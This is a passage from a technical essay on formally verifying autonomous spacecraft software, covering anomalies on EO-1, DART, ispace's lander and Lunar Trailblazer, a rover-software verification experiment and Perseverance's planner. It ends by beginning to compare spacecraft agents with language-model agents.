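EO-1 was already in orbit when JPL prepared a planner and an executive for it, initially for a six-month experiment. The code had more than 100,000 lines, and Chien describes the use of formal methods on it as limited. The team ran several static analyzers over all of it and generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's domain model. The Spin search of the planner model, which found no conflict over the data recorder, did not appear until 2009.

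In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues describe a program that generates checks from the domain model. If the model lists a resource or condition that an activity needs, the generated code checks for it just before the activity starts. For example, the recorder can hold 63 files, so before a recording starts, the code checks that there is still room for the number of files specified in the planner's model.

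Such a check helps if the situation has changed since the planner made its plan. It doesn't help if the domain model is wrong, because the program copies the error into the check. The printed example for calibrating Hyperion, one of the satellite's two imaging instruments, may contain such an error. According to the text and the comments in the code, the instrument's cover must be open, but the planner's rule and the generated check both require it to be closed. The comments may be wrong and the rule right, but comparing the rule with the check couldn't settle the matter, because the two always agree.

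The team's tests varied 38 parameters. Even two values for each would give 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion, and the team expected to have time for about 2,400 tests. A simulator determined whether the executive's commands had violated the satellite's constraints, so an error in the simulator could go undetected however many tests the team ran.

The team also had a record of the same spacecraft in flight, which most missions lack before launch. The team had the planner generate commands for past observation requests and compared them with the commands operators had actually sent. A difference in order, for instance, might reveal a constraint the modelers had overlooked. Operations staff from several specialties reviewed the comparisons.

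Even so, *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, reports that errors in the planner's and executive's models were the most common cause of anomalies. Many of these errors went undetected in testing because the mission had no high-fidelity testbed and the team's simulators were built on several incorrect assumptions. The 2003 test plan rated some testbeds as high-fidelity, but only because they ran the satellite's real flight software, which could still receive unrealistic readings from simulated hardware.

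### Four layers of safeguards

Experts on each part of the satellite helped to identify more than 80 ways in which incorrect operations could harm it. For each hazard, the team considered safeguards in four places: the operators' procedures, the planner, the executive and the basic flight software. It built every safeguard that took a reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples:

| Layer | Instrument stays on too long and overheats | Instrument is exposed to the Sun |
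|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that a turn-off command follows each turn-on command soon enough | Check the satellite's orientation while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules the two commands within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Turns the instrument off if it exceeds the limit | Refuses to start a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into a safe configuration |

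The layers also worked at different speeds. The planner took tens of minutes to respond to events, and the executive took seconds.

### What went wrong in 2004 and 2005

On 1 April 2004, EO-1 photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. It was then supposed to copy the image from its recorder into memory and run two programs on it. One would immediately classify the surface as snow, water, ice or land, and the other would look for clouds an hour later. The copying worked, but a bug in the flight software's time code caused the executive to time out while waiting for confirmation and record a failure.

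The planner had already committed to the first program and could no longer cancel it, but the executive did not start it because the executive's records showed no copied image. The planner removed the second program from the schedule in time. Both layers responded correctly to a false record, and the satellite lost only the image analysis.

The team's rule was

G (analyzing image → image copied)

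A proof over the team's own model would have confirmed this rule, which also held in flight. To find the anomaly, an engineer would have had to check a second property, that a successful copy always leads to an analysis. The verification model would also have needed separate variables for the copying and the executive's record of it, because with a single variable for both, the record can't be wrong. Tran and colleagues suggest having the executive check several records before it concludes that a command has failed.

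On 15 July 2004, the satellite was supposed to transmit its stored images and then erase them, but it did neither. One rule let the executive switch on the transceiver only if the transceiver's voltage and current were already at the correct level. Those readings are valid only after the transceiver is on, so the condition could not be met. Operators started the transmission by hand. No images were lost, because another rule kept the executive from erasing images it had not sent. The team removed the faulty rule.

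The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulation held both readings constant at their "on" values. What a model checker would have found depends on what the engineer assumed about the readings:

| Readings while the transceiver is off | Can it ever switch on? | Does it switch on for every contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct, as in the testbed | Yes | Yes |
| Correct or incorrect | Yes | No |
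| Never correct, as on the satellite | No | No |

A proof that copied the testbed's assumption would therefore have missed the error. But an engineer could have exposed it by letting the readings take any value, just as allowing turns of any length could have exposed the wrong 20-minute limit on Deep Space 1.

The anomaly of 31 January 2005 began when operators arranged an extra contact outside the planner's schedule and switched the transceiver on by hand. The planner was updated to show that the transceiver was on. The next scheduled contact began with a command to switch it on, which the domain model allowed only if it was off, so the planner deleted the contact. The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, but the planner did not restore the contact because inserting it so close to its scheduled time was risky. The team then removed the requirement that the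 transceiver be off before a command to switch it on, a repair that Tran and colleagues call "not ideal" but harmless to the satellite.

In a model where only the planner operates the transceiver, every contact switches it on and then off, so the rule never causes a conflict and a proof would have passed. If the model also included operators who could use the switch at any time, a model checker would find the missed contact within a few steps. This anomaly was probably the easiest to expose through formal analysis, since everyone knew that operators sent the satellite commands.

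The executive and the flight software, the layers below the planner, could block a harmful command from it, but they could not detect when it failed to send a command it should have sent.

On 26 February 2005, after EO-1 photographed an area in Peru, the executive commanded the other imaging instrument's cover to close. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that the executive did not process the new reading in time and sent the command again. The executive had to wait for every task in the basic flight software because they all had higher priority. The team was still looking for the cause of the extra load when it published its account.

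A proof that the cover always ends up closed would have succeeded and been correct. The verification model could have predicted the unnecessary second command only if it allowed for late readings. The repetition did no harm because the cover was already closed, but repeating a command such as "turn by ten degrees" could cause damage. A model checker could find such cases if the model allowed for late readings and for missing ones, like the sensor message that Deep Space 1 lost.

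Tran and colleagues again recommend checking more than one reading. Hyperion's covers have two, one showing whether the cover is open or closed and one showing how far it has opened. Checking both would protect against a faulty sensor, but it would probably have helped less in February 2005, because an overloaded processor can delay both readings.

### What redundancy achieves when layers share a mistake

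The usual argument for several layers of safeguards is that they are unlikely to fail at the same time. If each of *n* layers independently misses a dangerous command with probability *p*, the chance that all of them miss it is *pⁿ*. With four layers and *p* = 1%, that is one in 100 million. But suppose there is also a probability *c* that all the layers rest on the same false assumption and fail together. Then

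P(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

If *c* is 0.1%, two layers give a risk of 0.11% and four layers give 0.10%. The third and fourth layers barely reduce the risk, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared assumption.

EO-1's planner and executive shared many assumptions. The same team modeled the satellite for both, tested both against the same simulators, and generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model. The basic flight software was more independent because it had been running the satellite before the planner and executive were added. But the modelers had consulted its list of fault limits when they wrote the planner's rules, reasoning that acceptable operations should not trigger them. A wrong limit could therefore have ended up in the planner too.

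Operators had more independent information. In April and July 2004 they noticed at the next contact that the satellite had not done what they expected, and in July they could transmit the images themselves.

Adding checks also makes it more likely that one will block a harmless activity. If each of *n* checks has a small probability *q* of wrongly refusing an activity, the chance that at least one does so is roughly *nq*. In EO-1's anomalies, the software refused, deleted or repeated activities because of false alarms, and in July 2004 and January 2005 the rule that caused the problem was itself a constraint on the transceiver. Accepting some false alarms was sensible for a satellite that could try again on a later orbit, but a lander on its final descent can't wait for another attempt.

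### DART's perfect receiver

The official accounts of the DART, ispace lander and Lunar Trailblazer failures do not mention formal verification. We can therefore use these failures to identify what a proof would have had to assume, but not as evidence that a proof failed.

NASA launched the DART spacecraft on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. DART could not receive commands. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART used far more fuel than expected and collided with MUBLCOM less than 11 hours into a mission planned to last 24.

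DART's software continually estimated its position and speed and compared the estimate with measurements. If the estimated and measured positions differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from its main GPS receiver's readings. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 meters per second, so each new estimate drifted away from the measured position until the software reset it, about every three minutes. The thrusters kept firing in response to the bad data.

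In the simulator, the receiver measured velocity perfectly. The team knew that the real receiver's velocity measurement had an error. A poorly documented change had made the reset procedure use this measurement, but most of the team thought the software didn't use it. The people who tested the receiver and modeled it for the simulator therefore saw no need to correct the error or simulate it.

Another setting, called the gain, determined how strongly measurements corrected the estimate. A simplified calculation shows why it mattered. Suppose that once a second the software moves its estimated position forward at the measured velocity, then removes a fraction *k* of the difference between the estimated and measured positions. If the velocity is wrong by *b* meters per second, the difference before each correction grows toward

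*b*/*k* meters

With *b* = 0.6 and a gain of 0.1, the difference levels off at 6 meters. With a gain of 0.01 it heads for 60 meters. If the software resets at 50 meters, the first setting never causes a reset, while the second causes one about every three minutes. (The gains and the limit are invented, chosen to reproduce DART's cycle.)

DART's team had lowered the gain shortly before launch. After correcting a missing unit conversion in the simulator, the team adjusted the flight software to perform better in simulation. Because of schedule pressure, the team didn't test the change adequately. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

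If the receiver were assumed to be perfect, *b* would be zero and either gain could be proved safe. But DART's requirements allowed the velocity reading to be wrong by up to 2 meters per second. In the simplified version, staying under the 50-meter limit for every error in that range requires 2/*k* < 50, so the gain must be greater than 0.04. An attempted proof for 0.01 would fail. The investigators found that the real design couldn't tolerate a 2-meter-per-second error either. An engineer who took the range from the requirements rather than from the simulator could have discovered this before launch.

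DART's collision-avoidance system depended on the same navigation data. It activated 83 seconds before impact but could not act effectively. At impact, DART was moving toward MUBLCOM at 1.5 meters per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 meters away and retreating. The investigators recommended that such spacecraft have a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors, and that engineers validate simulators as rigorously as flight software. They also criticized the project's fault analysis, which had considered navigation components failing completely but not working badly. A verification model in which each sensor either works or is dead would omit the same case.

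### A correct reading that ispace's lander rejected

On 26 April 2023, the software on ispace's lander rejected a correct altitude reading. ispace (2023) explains that the lander's measured altitude rose sharply when it crossed a crater rim on the way to its landing site, because the ground dropped by about 3 kilometers. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, confirms that the laser rangefinder was working correctly. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The lander slowed to less than one meter per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometers above the surface when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

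The rule that rejected the reading was a safeguard against a broken sensor. In outline, it accepted a measured altitude *z* only if

|*z* − *h*| ≤ *D*

where *h* is the estimated altitude and *D* the largest plausible difference. This works as long as the estimate is approximately right. If the estimate is wrong by more than *D*, the rule discards the readings that could correct it.

A proof that a wildly wrong reading never affects the altitude estimate would have succeeded. To find the fault, an engineer would also have had to check that the estimate stays close to the true altitude whenever the sensor works. That property fails if the verification model includes a cliff higher than *D*, but the engineer might not have included one. ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.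 A proof based on the old route could have become obsolete without any change to the software.

### Lunar Trailblazer's reversed solar panels

The most fully documented recent case is Lunar Trailblazer, a probe that NASA launched on 26 February 2025 to map water on the Moon. Controllers lost contact the next day. NPR (2026), which obtained the investigators' report through a freedom-of-information request, puts the mission's cost at $72 million. The probe's software had pointed its solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun. The failure was in the safe-mode and fault-protection software, not in an onboard planner.

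NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces the pointing error to a sign convention. Engineers define positive rotation as the direction the fingers of the right hand curl when the thumb points along the axis. The software defined each panel's axis as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of inward, which reversed every rotation. The project's interface document specified that positive angles turn the panels clockwise, and a test before launch confirmed that they did. But the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had used the same wrong definition to calculate the panels' target angles, so the targets were consistent with the software.

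Janus, an earlier spacecraft that was supposed to reduce the risk for Lunar Trailblazer, had the same mistake, so comparing the two designs would not have revealed it. The project never ran an end-to-end test of the panels with the final software. In the test it did run, engineers noticed that the two panels turned in opposite directions but closed the issue with a note that the software allowed for this.

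A proof that the software turns the panels to their target angles would have succeeded. To find the error, the engineer would have had to state the property in terms of the Sun and take the direction of rotation from the interface document. On this mission, as on DART, the project's documents already contained the right information.

The reversed panels might not have been fatal by themselves. The threshold for detecting excess voltage was too low, so the fault protection repeatedly responded to a danger that didn't exist, causing resets. A specialist had worked out the correct value before launch, but it never reached the software. Controllers corrected the panels' position but not the settings in permanent memory, so the next reset turned the panels away again. The radio also came back misconfigured after resets, which kept controllers from sending further corrections. NASA concluded that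 the team could have recovered from any one of the anomalies, given enough time.

One of the contributing errors was well suited to model checking. The response to excess voltage was supposed to stop the safe-mode commands, but it used an abort command that was incompatible with the flight software, so both sets of commands ran at once and conflicted. NASA found that Lockheed Martin had not examined how its command sequences would affect the system when they ran simultaneously. But a model checker would have found the conflict only if the verification model had represented what the abort command actually did.

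A newer failure is still too poorly documented to classify. On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo entered safe mode during its burn to enter orbit around Mercury, which ended the burn early. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) reports that engineers had designed the maneuvers to tolerate unexpected events, and that the spacecraft reached a 75-hour orbit instead of the planned 58-hour one and needed no extra burns. Two days later, ESA had traced the problem to a "software glitch" but had not said whether the cause was a coding error or a wrong assumption.

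## How much does formal analysis find compared with testing, and why is it used so little?

Formal tools found more of the concurrency errors than testing did in a controlled experiment that NASA's Ames Research Center ran on the executive of a prototype rover. On real missions, testing has found far more problems overall, because engineers test everything and model-check very little. Formal analysis is rarely used because specifications are laborious to write, spacecraft are hard to describe in a form a tool can search, and few engineers have the skills.

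### Four teams and one executive

The missions don't show whether formal analysis finds more than testing, because nobody applied both to the same code with comparable effort. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, describes an attempt at such a comparison using the executive of K9, the experimental rover at Ames. The executive had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 implemented its core functions, and nearly every component ran as a separate task.

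Eight people worked in teams of two. Each person had 16 hours for each of three successive versions of the program, which adds up to nearly 400 hours. The teams used different methods:

- Testing: the team ran plans and compared the results with what the plans called for.
- Model checking: the team used Java PathFinder, which by then searched Java programs directly instead of translating them into Promela.
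- Runtime analysis: the team used two tools that examine actual runs, JPaX and DBRover.
- Static analysis: the team used PolySpace Verifier, a commercial tool for C programs.

JPaX can detect a possible deadlock in a run that finished normally. It records the order in which tasks take locks. If one task takes lock 1 and then lock 2, while another takes lock 2 and then lock 1, each could end up holding the lock that the other needs. JPaX also warns of a race condition if several tasks use a variable and no single lock protects it every time. DBRover compares a run with formulas in a temporal logic that includes time limits. For example,

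G (drive 1 ends → F[0,10] drive 2 starts)

means that whenever the first drive ends, the second starts within 10 seconds.

The experimenters took 12 real errors from the developers' records and put them back into the code. They used one for training, and another turned out to be in code that could never run. That left four deadlocks, one race condition and five errors in carrying out plans. Brat and colleagues discuss three of the deadlocks individually:

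| Planted error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Race condition | Missed | Found in every version | Found in the last version |
| Five plan errors | Found the fewest, at most three | Found the most | In between |

Runtime analysis with JPaX missed the most complex deadlock because JPaX checks only locks, and the tasks in this deadlock were waiting for signals. The deadlock that stopped Deep Space 1's executive was the same kind, so JPaX would probably have missed it too.

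The testers set out to try malformed plans but did not go through the possibilities systematically, and they missed two plan errors that occurred only with such plans. But they found two deadlocks that the experimenters hadn't known about, by changing the tasks' priorities and inserting pauses to disturb the order in which tasks ran. This technique needs no verification model, and none of Deep Space 1's tests had deliberately used it.

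### The errors nobody had planted

The teams reported 18 errors that the experimenters had not planted, three of them deadlocks and the rest plan errors. The model checking team found only two of these, and another team also found each of them. Testing and runtime analysis each found many, and the errors they found were often different.

Brat and colleagues excluded the unknown errors from their comparison because they couldn't tell how many were distinct. Without a model checker's error trace, a tester may see only that the rover did the wrong thing, and two such reports can have the same cause. The exclusion was reasonable, but it removed the results least favorable to model checking.

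### False alarms and lost time

The experimenters had given the model checking team a simplified treatment of time, in which any comparison of times could come out either way. This covered everything the real program could do, but it also allowed impossible runs. The team found an error almost at once and then spent hours establishing that the trace was impossible. (The underlying error later proved to be real, although that particular trace wasn't.)

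The team then wrote its own version, in which the clock started at zero and, at each reading, either stayed the same or jumped forward, up to a maximum. This version produced fewer false alarms but could miss errors, which the team accepted because it didn't understand the program well enough to judge the traces. False alarms became rarer with each version as the team learned the code.

The testers raised two false alarms and the runtime analysis team raised one, all because they misunderstood what the executive was supposed to do. For example, the executive could look deadlocked when it was waiting for another plan.

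Model checking also took more preparation, most of it in the first version. The tool was so slow on a program of this size that the team kept it running almost constantly in the second and third versions. Some of the preparation contained mistakes. The experimenters had marked stretches of code for the tool to treat as single steps, and some of these marks would have hidden errors. They had also supplied a program that was supposed to generate every possible plan up to a certain size, but it left some out, so the team missed a plan error until the last version.

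The static analysis team worked on different errors in a C translation, so Brat and colleagues did not compare its results with the others. The tool usually took about eight hours to run, but once took 23. It flagged so many possible errors that the team overlooked some obvious ones and reported many that weren't real. While reading the flagged code, the team also noticed four logic errors of a kind the tool doesn't check for.

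### What eight people can show

Brat and colleagues say that their results do not generalize and that they can't draw statistically valid conclusions. Two equally good methods can find different numbers of errors by chance. If each has a 60% chance of finding any given error, their totals out of ten errors will differ by two or more about half the time.

The teams also differed in more than their methods. The experimenters assigned people to the method they knew best, and one member of the model checking team had helped develop Java PathFinder. Several experimenters had built the tools they were comparing. The testing team skipped tests of individual components for lack of time. On the other hand, developers had already found every planted error once, so the experimenters expected testers to find them more easily.

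Model checking's advantage on deadlocks and races is the most believable result, because these errors depend on how concurrent operations interleave, which testers can't control. There is no similar reason to expect model checking to do better on plan errors, and it didn't beat runtime analysis there.

### The 580 problem reports

The record for Deep Space 1 is much larger. Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports on Remote Agent between April 1997 and April 1999. Bernard and colleagues count 233 on the planner, 100 on the executive and 85 on the diagnosis system. Another 77 concerned the system as a whole, 30 the simulator, 22 the RAX manager, 22 communication and 11 other areas.

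Bernard and colleagues sorted the problem reports on the planner, executive and diagnosis system into domain model problems, engine problems and others. The planner had far more domain model problems than engine problems. Most of the executive's problems fell under "other" and came from connecting it to the planner and the diagnosis system. The next largest group concerned its models, and more of these appeared each time the team moved to a more realistic testbed, where details of the flight software became clear.

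The 1997 Spin study made five findings, and 5 divided by 580 is about 0.9%. That figure says almost nothing about how model checking compares with testing:

- The 580 are reports, not errors. Some are requests for changes or reminders to check something, and it is unclear whether the Spin findings are among them.
- The reports cover the entire system over two years. The study covered part of an early version of the executive and checked two properties.
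- The effort was different. The study took about 13 person-weeks. The formal test program alone occupied four half-time engineers for six months, or about a person-year, and many reports came from developers rather than from those tests.

The Spin study looks much better when the comparison with testing is limited to the code it examined. Those core services gave the executive's programmers their command language, which Bernard and colleagues say caused a negligible number of problem reports. Finding four important errors there was therefore a substantial result.

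### Why a few rare errors can matter more than many common ones

Testing removes common errors and leaves rare ones behind. Suppose that an error occurs with probability *p* in each run, independently of other runs. The chance that it stays hidden through *n* tests and then occurs in the next run, the flight, is

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 300 tests, this gives:

| Chance of the error in one run | Chance that it survives 300 tests | Chance that it survives and then occurs in flight |
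|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 0.01% |

After *n* test runs, the most dangerous remaining errors are those that occur about once in *n* runs, because testing usually catches more common errors and rarer ones seldom occur. A thousand more tests would only shift the danger to rarer errors. A model checker's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on how often the error occurs, as long as the verification model includes the error and the search reaches it.

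Counting reports also does not account for severity. A problem that delays a picture and a deadlock that leaves an engine running would each count as one report. A proper comparison of methods would multiply each error's chance of occurring in flight by the harm it would do, but nobody has the data for that.

### Checking an engine once for many missions

Bernard and colleagues conclude that a project should verify the logic of its engines with formal methods, especially engines that run many tasks at once, like the executive. They concede that this is expensive, but an engine stays the same from one mission to the next, so several missions can share the cost.

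This argument depends on how often missions reuse the engine and how little they change it. Suppose that verification costs *F* once, that each mission spends *r* on rechecking its changes, and that it saves *s* on testing and repairs. Verification then pays for itself after *m* missions if

*m*(*s* − *r*) > *F*

With invented figures of 60 person-weeks for *F*, 15 for *s* and 5 for *r*, it takes more than six missions.

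Few engines have flown that often. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists earlier onboard planners, and Remote Agent's appears once. CASPER, the onboard version of EO-1's planner, also flew on IPEX, a small satellite that operated in 2013 and 2014. A third system, MEXEC, flew on the ASTERIA satellite in 2019, and NASA also chose it for the CADRE lunar rovers. Engines also change between missions, and even within one. Deep Space 1's team altered the scheduler that ran the executive's tasks, and the code that failed in flight was new. So the savings alone would probably not have paid for formal verification. A better reason to use it is that a single error in an engine can end a mission.

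### Chien's four obstacles

Chien's 2022 survey of autonomy software in space shows how limited the use of formal methods has been. His definition is broad and includes static analysis:

| Software | Formal methods |
|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Spin on part of the executive |
| EO-1's planner and executive | Static analysis, checks generated from the domain model |
| IPEX's planner | Static analysis |
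| WATCH and AEGIS, image analysis and targeting software on Mars rovers | Static analysis |
| Curiosity's flight software | Spin on critical concurrent code, static analysis, code generated from specifications |
| Perseverance's onboard planner, in 2022 | Static analysis |

If static analysis didn't count, IPEX, WATCH, AEGIS and Perseverance's planner would have no entry.

Chien gives four reasons for this, beginning with specification. A formal tool needs precise descriptions of what it is analyzing, how that thing behaves and the conditions to check. When an engineer looks for race conditions in ordinary code, the program and the definition of its programming language supply the first two. For a planner, someone must also describe how it builds plans and what makes a plan acceptable. Chien calls this a tremendous amount of work, and adds that the descriptions may be wrong and need checking.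 In the K9 experiment, the runtime analysis team often skipped this work and left DBRover unused, because for a small plan it was quicker to read the output than to write the formulas.

Even engineers who know what they want to state may lack a suitable language for it, which Chien calls the representation problem. A spacecraft planner must handle pointing and geometry, continuous quantities such as battery charge, on-off switches, and timescales of both seconds and days. Each of these is difficult for formal tools, and space missions often involve all of them. Chien notes that a real mission doesn't need the most general kinds of logic because it has a limited number of objects and activities, but engineers still need tools that can better describe such systems.

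Tractability is a problem because a system often has too many possible states to search exhaustively, which is known as state explosion. If each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, a thousand times as much computing power makes room for only about ten more variables. Chien regards incomplete searches as a more efficient form of testing.

The last obstacle is a lack of expertise. World-class specialists did the concurrency analysis for Curiosity, and most projects have nobody comparable. An engineer has to know which details to keep and how to state a property so that the tool can check it. Even push-button tools require some expertise. Brat and colleagues concluded that users of an advanced static analyzer must understand its algorithms to use it well.

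Chien still considers formal methods essential for the future, because the alternatives also scale badly. The number of test cases explodes as software becomes more autonomous, and human review takes too much labor. He also cites estimates of how many defects remain in released software. The space shuttle's avionics, which NASA checked unusually thoroughly, had 0.1 per thousand lines. Leading software companies had 0.2, and a broad survey found 1.4. At these rates, the 56,000 lines of Perseverance's planner would contain about 6, 11 or 78 defects.

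### Perseverance's planner

The planner took control of most of the rover's activities on 5 October 2023. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that operators previously sent fixed schedules with generous margins, which wasted time and energy when activities finished early. Now they specify when an activity may run and what it depends on, and the planner adjusts the schedule on Mars.

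Deep Space 1's planner could backtrack until it ran out of time. The designers of Perseverance's planner avoided this problem by having it take activities in order of priority, put each one where it satisfies the constraints, and never move it afterward. The planner may therefore leave out an activity that a longer search could have fitted in. But the design let the team prove that the planner always finishes, by showing that every part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work. One part, a numerical search for the right heating time, had no such guarantee, so the team replaced it with a table. Reich and Chien class this analysis as an informal method. It covers every input, as a formal proof would, but it applies to the algorithm rather than the code.

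The team did most of its checking by testing. By February 2025 it had completed 182 test cases and filed 59 problem reports. For the first release, Parjan and Gaines count 57 anomalies, including several critical ones related to heating. The rover's motors and instruments must be warm before use, and how long that takes depends on the time of day, what else has recently warmed the same part of the rover, and whether the rover sleeps in the meantime.

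Heating is hard to model-check for the reasons Chien gives under representation. The rules for dependencies between activities would be much easier to check. One activity may require that another has succeeded, or only that it has finished or was never scheduled. Parjan and Gaines list seven test cases for these rules, mostly using chains of four activities. If each activity can succeed, fail, run too long or never start, four activities have 4⁴ = 256 combinations of outcomes, which a model checker could easily cover. But the serious problems were mostly in heating, so model checking the dependencies might not have found much.

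The planner may not have been model-checked. Parjan and Gaines write that developers of Perseverance's flight software, including some of the planner's developers, used model checking and static analysis. But for the planner itself, Reich and Chien list only a static analyzer, CodeSonar, and two tools that look for memory errors during tests, Valgrind and AddressSanitizer. The model checking was therefore probably done on other parts of the flight software.

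*Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes three trials of the planner on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities. In the last, it controlled the rover for a whole Martian day and carried out real work.

By early 2025, operators had filed 25 anomaly reports connected with the new way of working, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. Six involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes three and a half of these failures to heating, one to a ground process and one and a half to the planner's code. In the failure attributed entirely to the code, a flaw made the rover reject a plan after operators had activated it in an unusual way. In the other, the code was only part of the reason that an activity was not scheduled.

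Two known defects in 56,000 lines is about 0.04 per thousand lines, less than half the space shuttle's rate. But this counts only defects that have caused trouble in flight, so the true rate may be much higher. Comparing the 59 problems found in testing with the six found in flight has the same weakness, because it leaves out errors that neither revealed.

The planner has performed well since then. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the planner had revised its schedule 10,688 times by 25 September 2025, and that no anomaly had forced operators back to fixed schedules. Chien (2026), in a talk with the same title, reports that it had run over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days by December 2025.

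This is good evidence that a mission can fly a large planner safely with little formal verification, but the circumstances were favorable. The team began its main tests after about 500 Martian days of operations, so it could use real plans, temperatures and battery readings. Because it had these data, it dropped formal Monte Carlo tests, which cover many random combinations of conditions. Reich and Chien say that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been used from landing. Operators could also have returned to the old method at any time. A spacecraft entering orbit on its first visit to a planet has neither advantage.

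### Is the difficulty temporary?

Havelund and Visser estimated that the 1997 study would have taken a single day if translation had been automatic and the programmer had done the checking. This suggests that model checking is rare because the tools are immature. If so, the obstacles Chien describes should shrink as the tools improve.

The K9 experiment tested part of this prediction. Java PathFinder did not need anyone to write a separate model of the Java program, though the experimenters had to translate the original C++ into Java by hand. The team still spent much of its time learning what the program did, simplifying it and deciding which errors were real. The experiment did not test the other part, because the people using the model checker hadn't written the executive. Its developer could probably have dismissed the first false alarm in minutes.

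The optimists' case is strong where the code is small and concurrent and the property is simple, such as "no deadlock", because the specification takes little work to write and testing is at its weakest. Chien's caution fits domain models and planners better. Their errors often concern heat, power and time, and an engineer has to know the spacecraft well to say what counts as an error. Better tools for searching programs won't supply that knowledge.

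Brat and colleagues recommend runtime analysis as one of the first checks on any new code, because it needs few resources and rarely raises false alarms. They also combined it with model checking in a new system. The model checker generates every plan structure up to a certain size, along with the formulas each plan should satisfy. The real executive then runs the plans while a monitor checks the formulas. Nobody has to write formulas by hand, and the tests include malformed plans of the kind that the K9 testers had missed. The system still checks only one run of each plan at a time, so it could miss a badly timed switch between tasks.

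### Requirements, monitors and executives in 2025 and 2026

Recent work attacks the specification problem directly. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English and turns them into temporal logic. A rule such as "whenever exposing, the spacecraft shall immediately satisfy pointing at target" would become

G (exposing → pointing at target)

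In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four case studies in which they wrote requirements in FRET and then used them as the basis for specifications in several formal methods. They found FRET suitable for drawing out and understanding requirements, and for tracing each part of a specification to its requirement. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) adds patterns based on requirements in the published literature, written both in temporal logic and for FRET. An engineer can choose a pattern and fill in the details instead of composing a formula.

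These tools make it easier to state requirements correctly. They help less with finding requirements nobody thought of, although a catalogue may remind an engineer of one.

Runtime monitors have seen more practical use. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown them on drones, using a system called Copilot that generates a monitor in C from a description of the property. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a monitor that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. Since the monitor ran in the same vehicle as the flight software, the team needed evidence that it would do no harm. They used a tool called CopilotVerifier to prove that the generated C code was correct. The proof method, bisimulation, shows that two programs that start in matching states will still match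 after every step. The team used randomized tests to show that the monitor wouldn't crash, and tests and measurements to show that it stayed within its time and memory limits.

This division of labor avoids much of the tractability problem because a monitor is far smaller than the software it checks, which makes a proof about it feasible. But the proof doesn't establish that "GPS signal present" is the right condition, or that the signal is accurate. DART's monitor would have needed to account for the possibility that a working receiver could report the wrong velocity.

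In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues propose an Aerospace Corporation framework that combines in-flight monitoring with ground tests of the whole control loop at each stage. They demonstrate it on a system that learned by trial and error to control a spacecraft's orientation, though this is a case study rather than a flight record.

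Plan executives are good candidates for proof because one executive can run the plans of many missions. NASA's PLEXIL is both a language for writing plans and an executive that runs them. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses PLEXIL 6.1.3 to represent the kind of autonomy that has flown, and compares it with newer methods on 16 simulated maintenance and delivery missions. In one setup PLEXIL runs procedures written by hand, and in another it runs plans from EUROPA, a planner that works from a domain model. Two of the missions involve a wrong record, so an executive could follow its plan perfectly and still fail, as EO-1's did in April 2004 when its records showed no copied image.

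## What does this record imply for verifying AI agents?

Formal verification should work well on the ordinary software around a language model, such as the code that runs its tools, assigns its tasks and limits what it may do. It can establish much less about the model itself, and it can't show that the finished work is what the user wanted. False assumptions caused several of the worst spacecraft failures, and they threaten AI agents just as much.

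### A spacecraft agent and a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when a program called a runtime connects it to tools. The model writes a request such as "look up order 1234". The runtime detects this tool call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

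Remote Agent's parts have rough counterparts in such a system:

| Spacecraft agent | Language-model agent | Consequence for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model that engineers can read | Billions of learned numbers | No rules to translate for a model checker |
| Executive | Runtime | Model checking applies as before |
| Fixed set of commands | Tools, some of which run any code the model writes | Rules cover known tools better than free-form code |
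| Goals in a fixed vocabulary | Requests in ordinary language | The property to check is often unclear |

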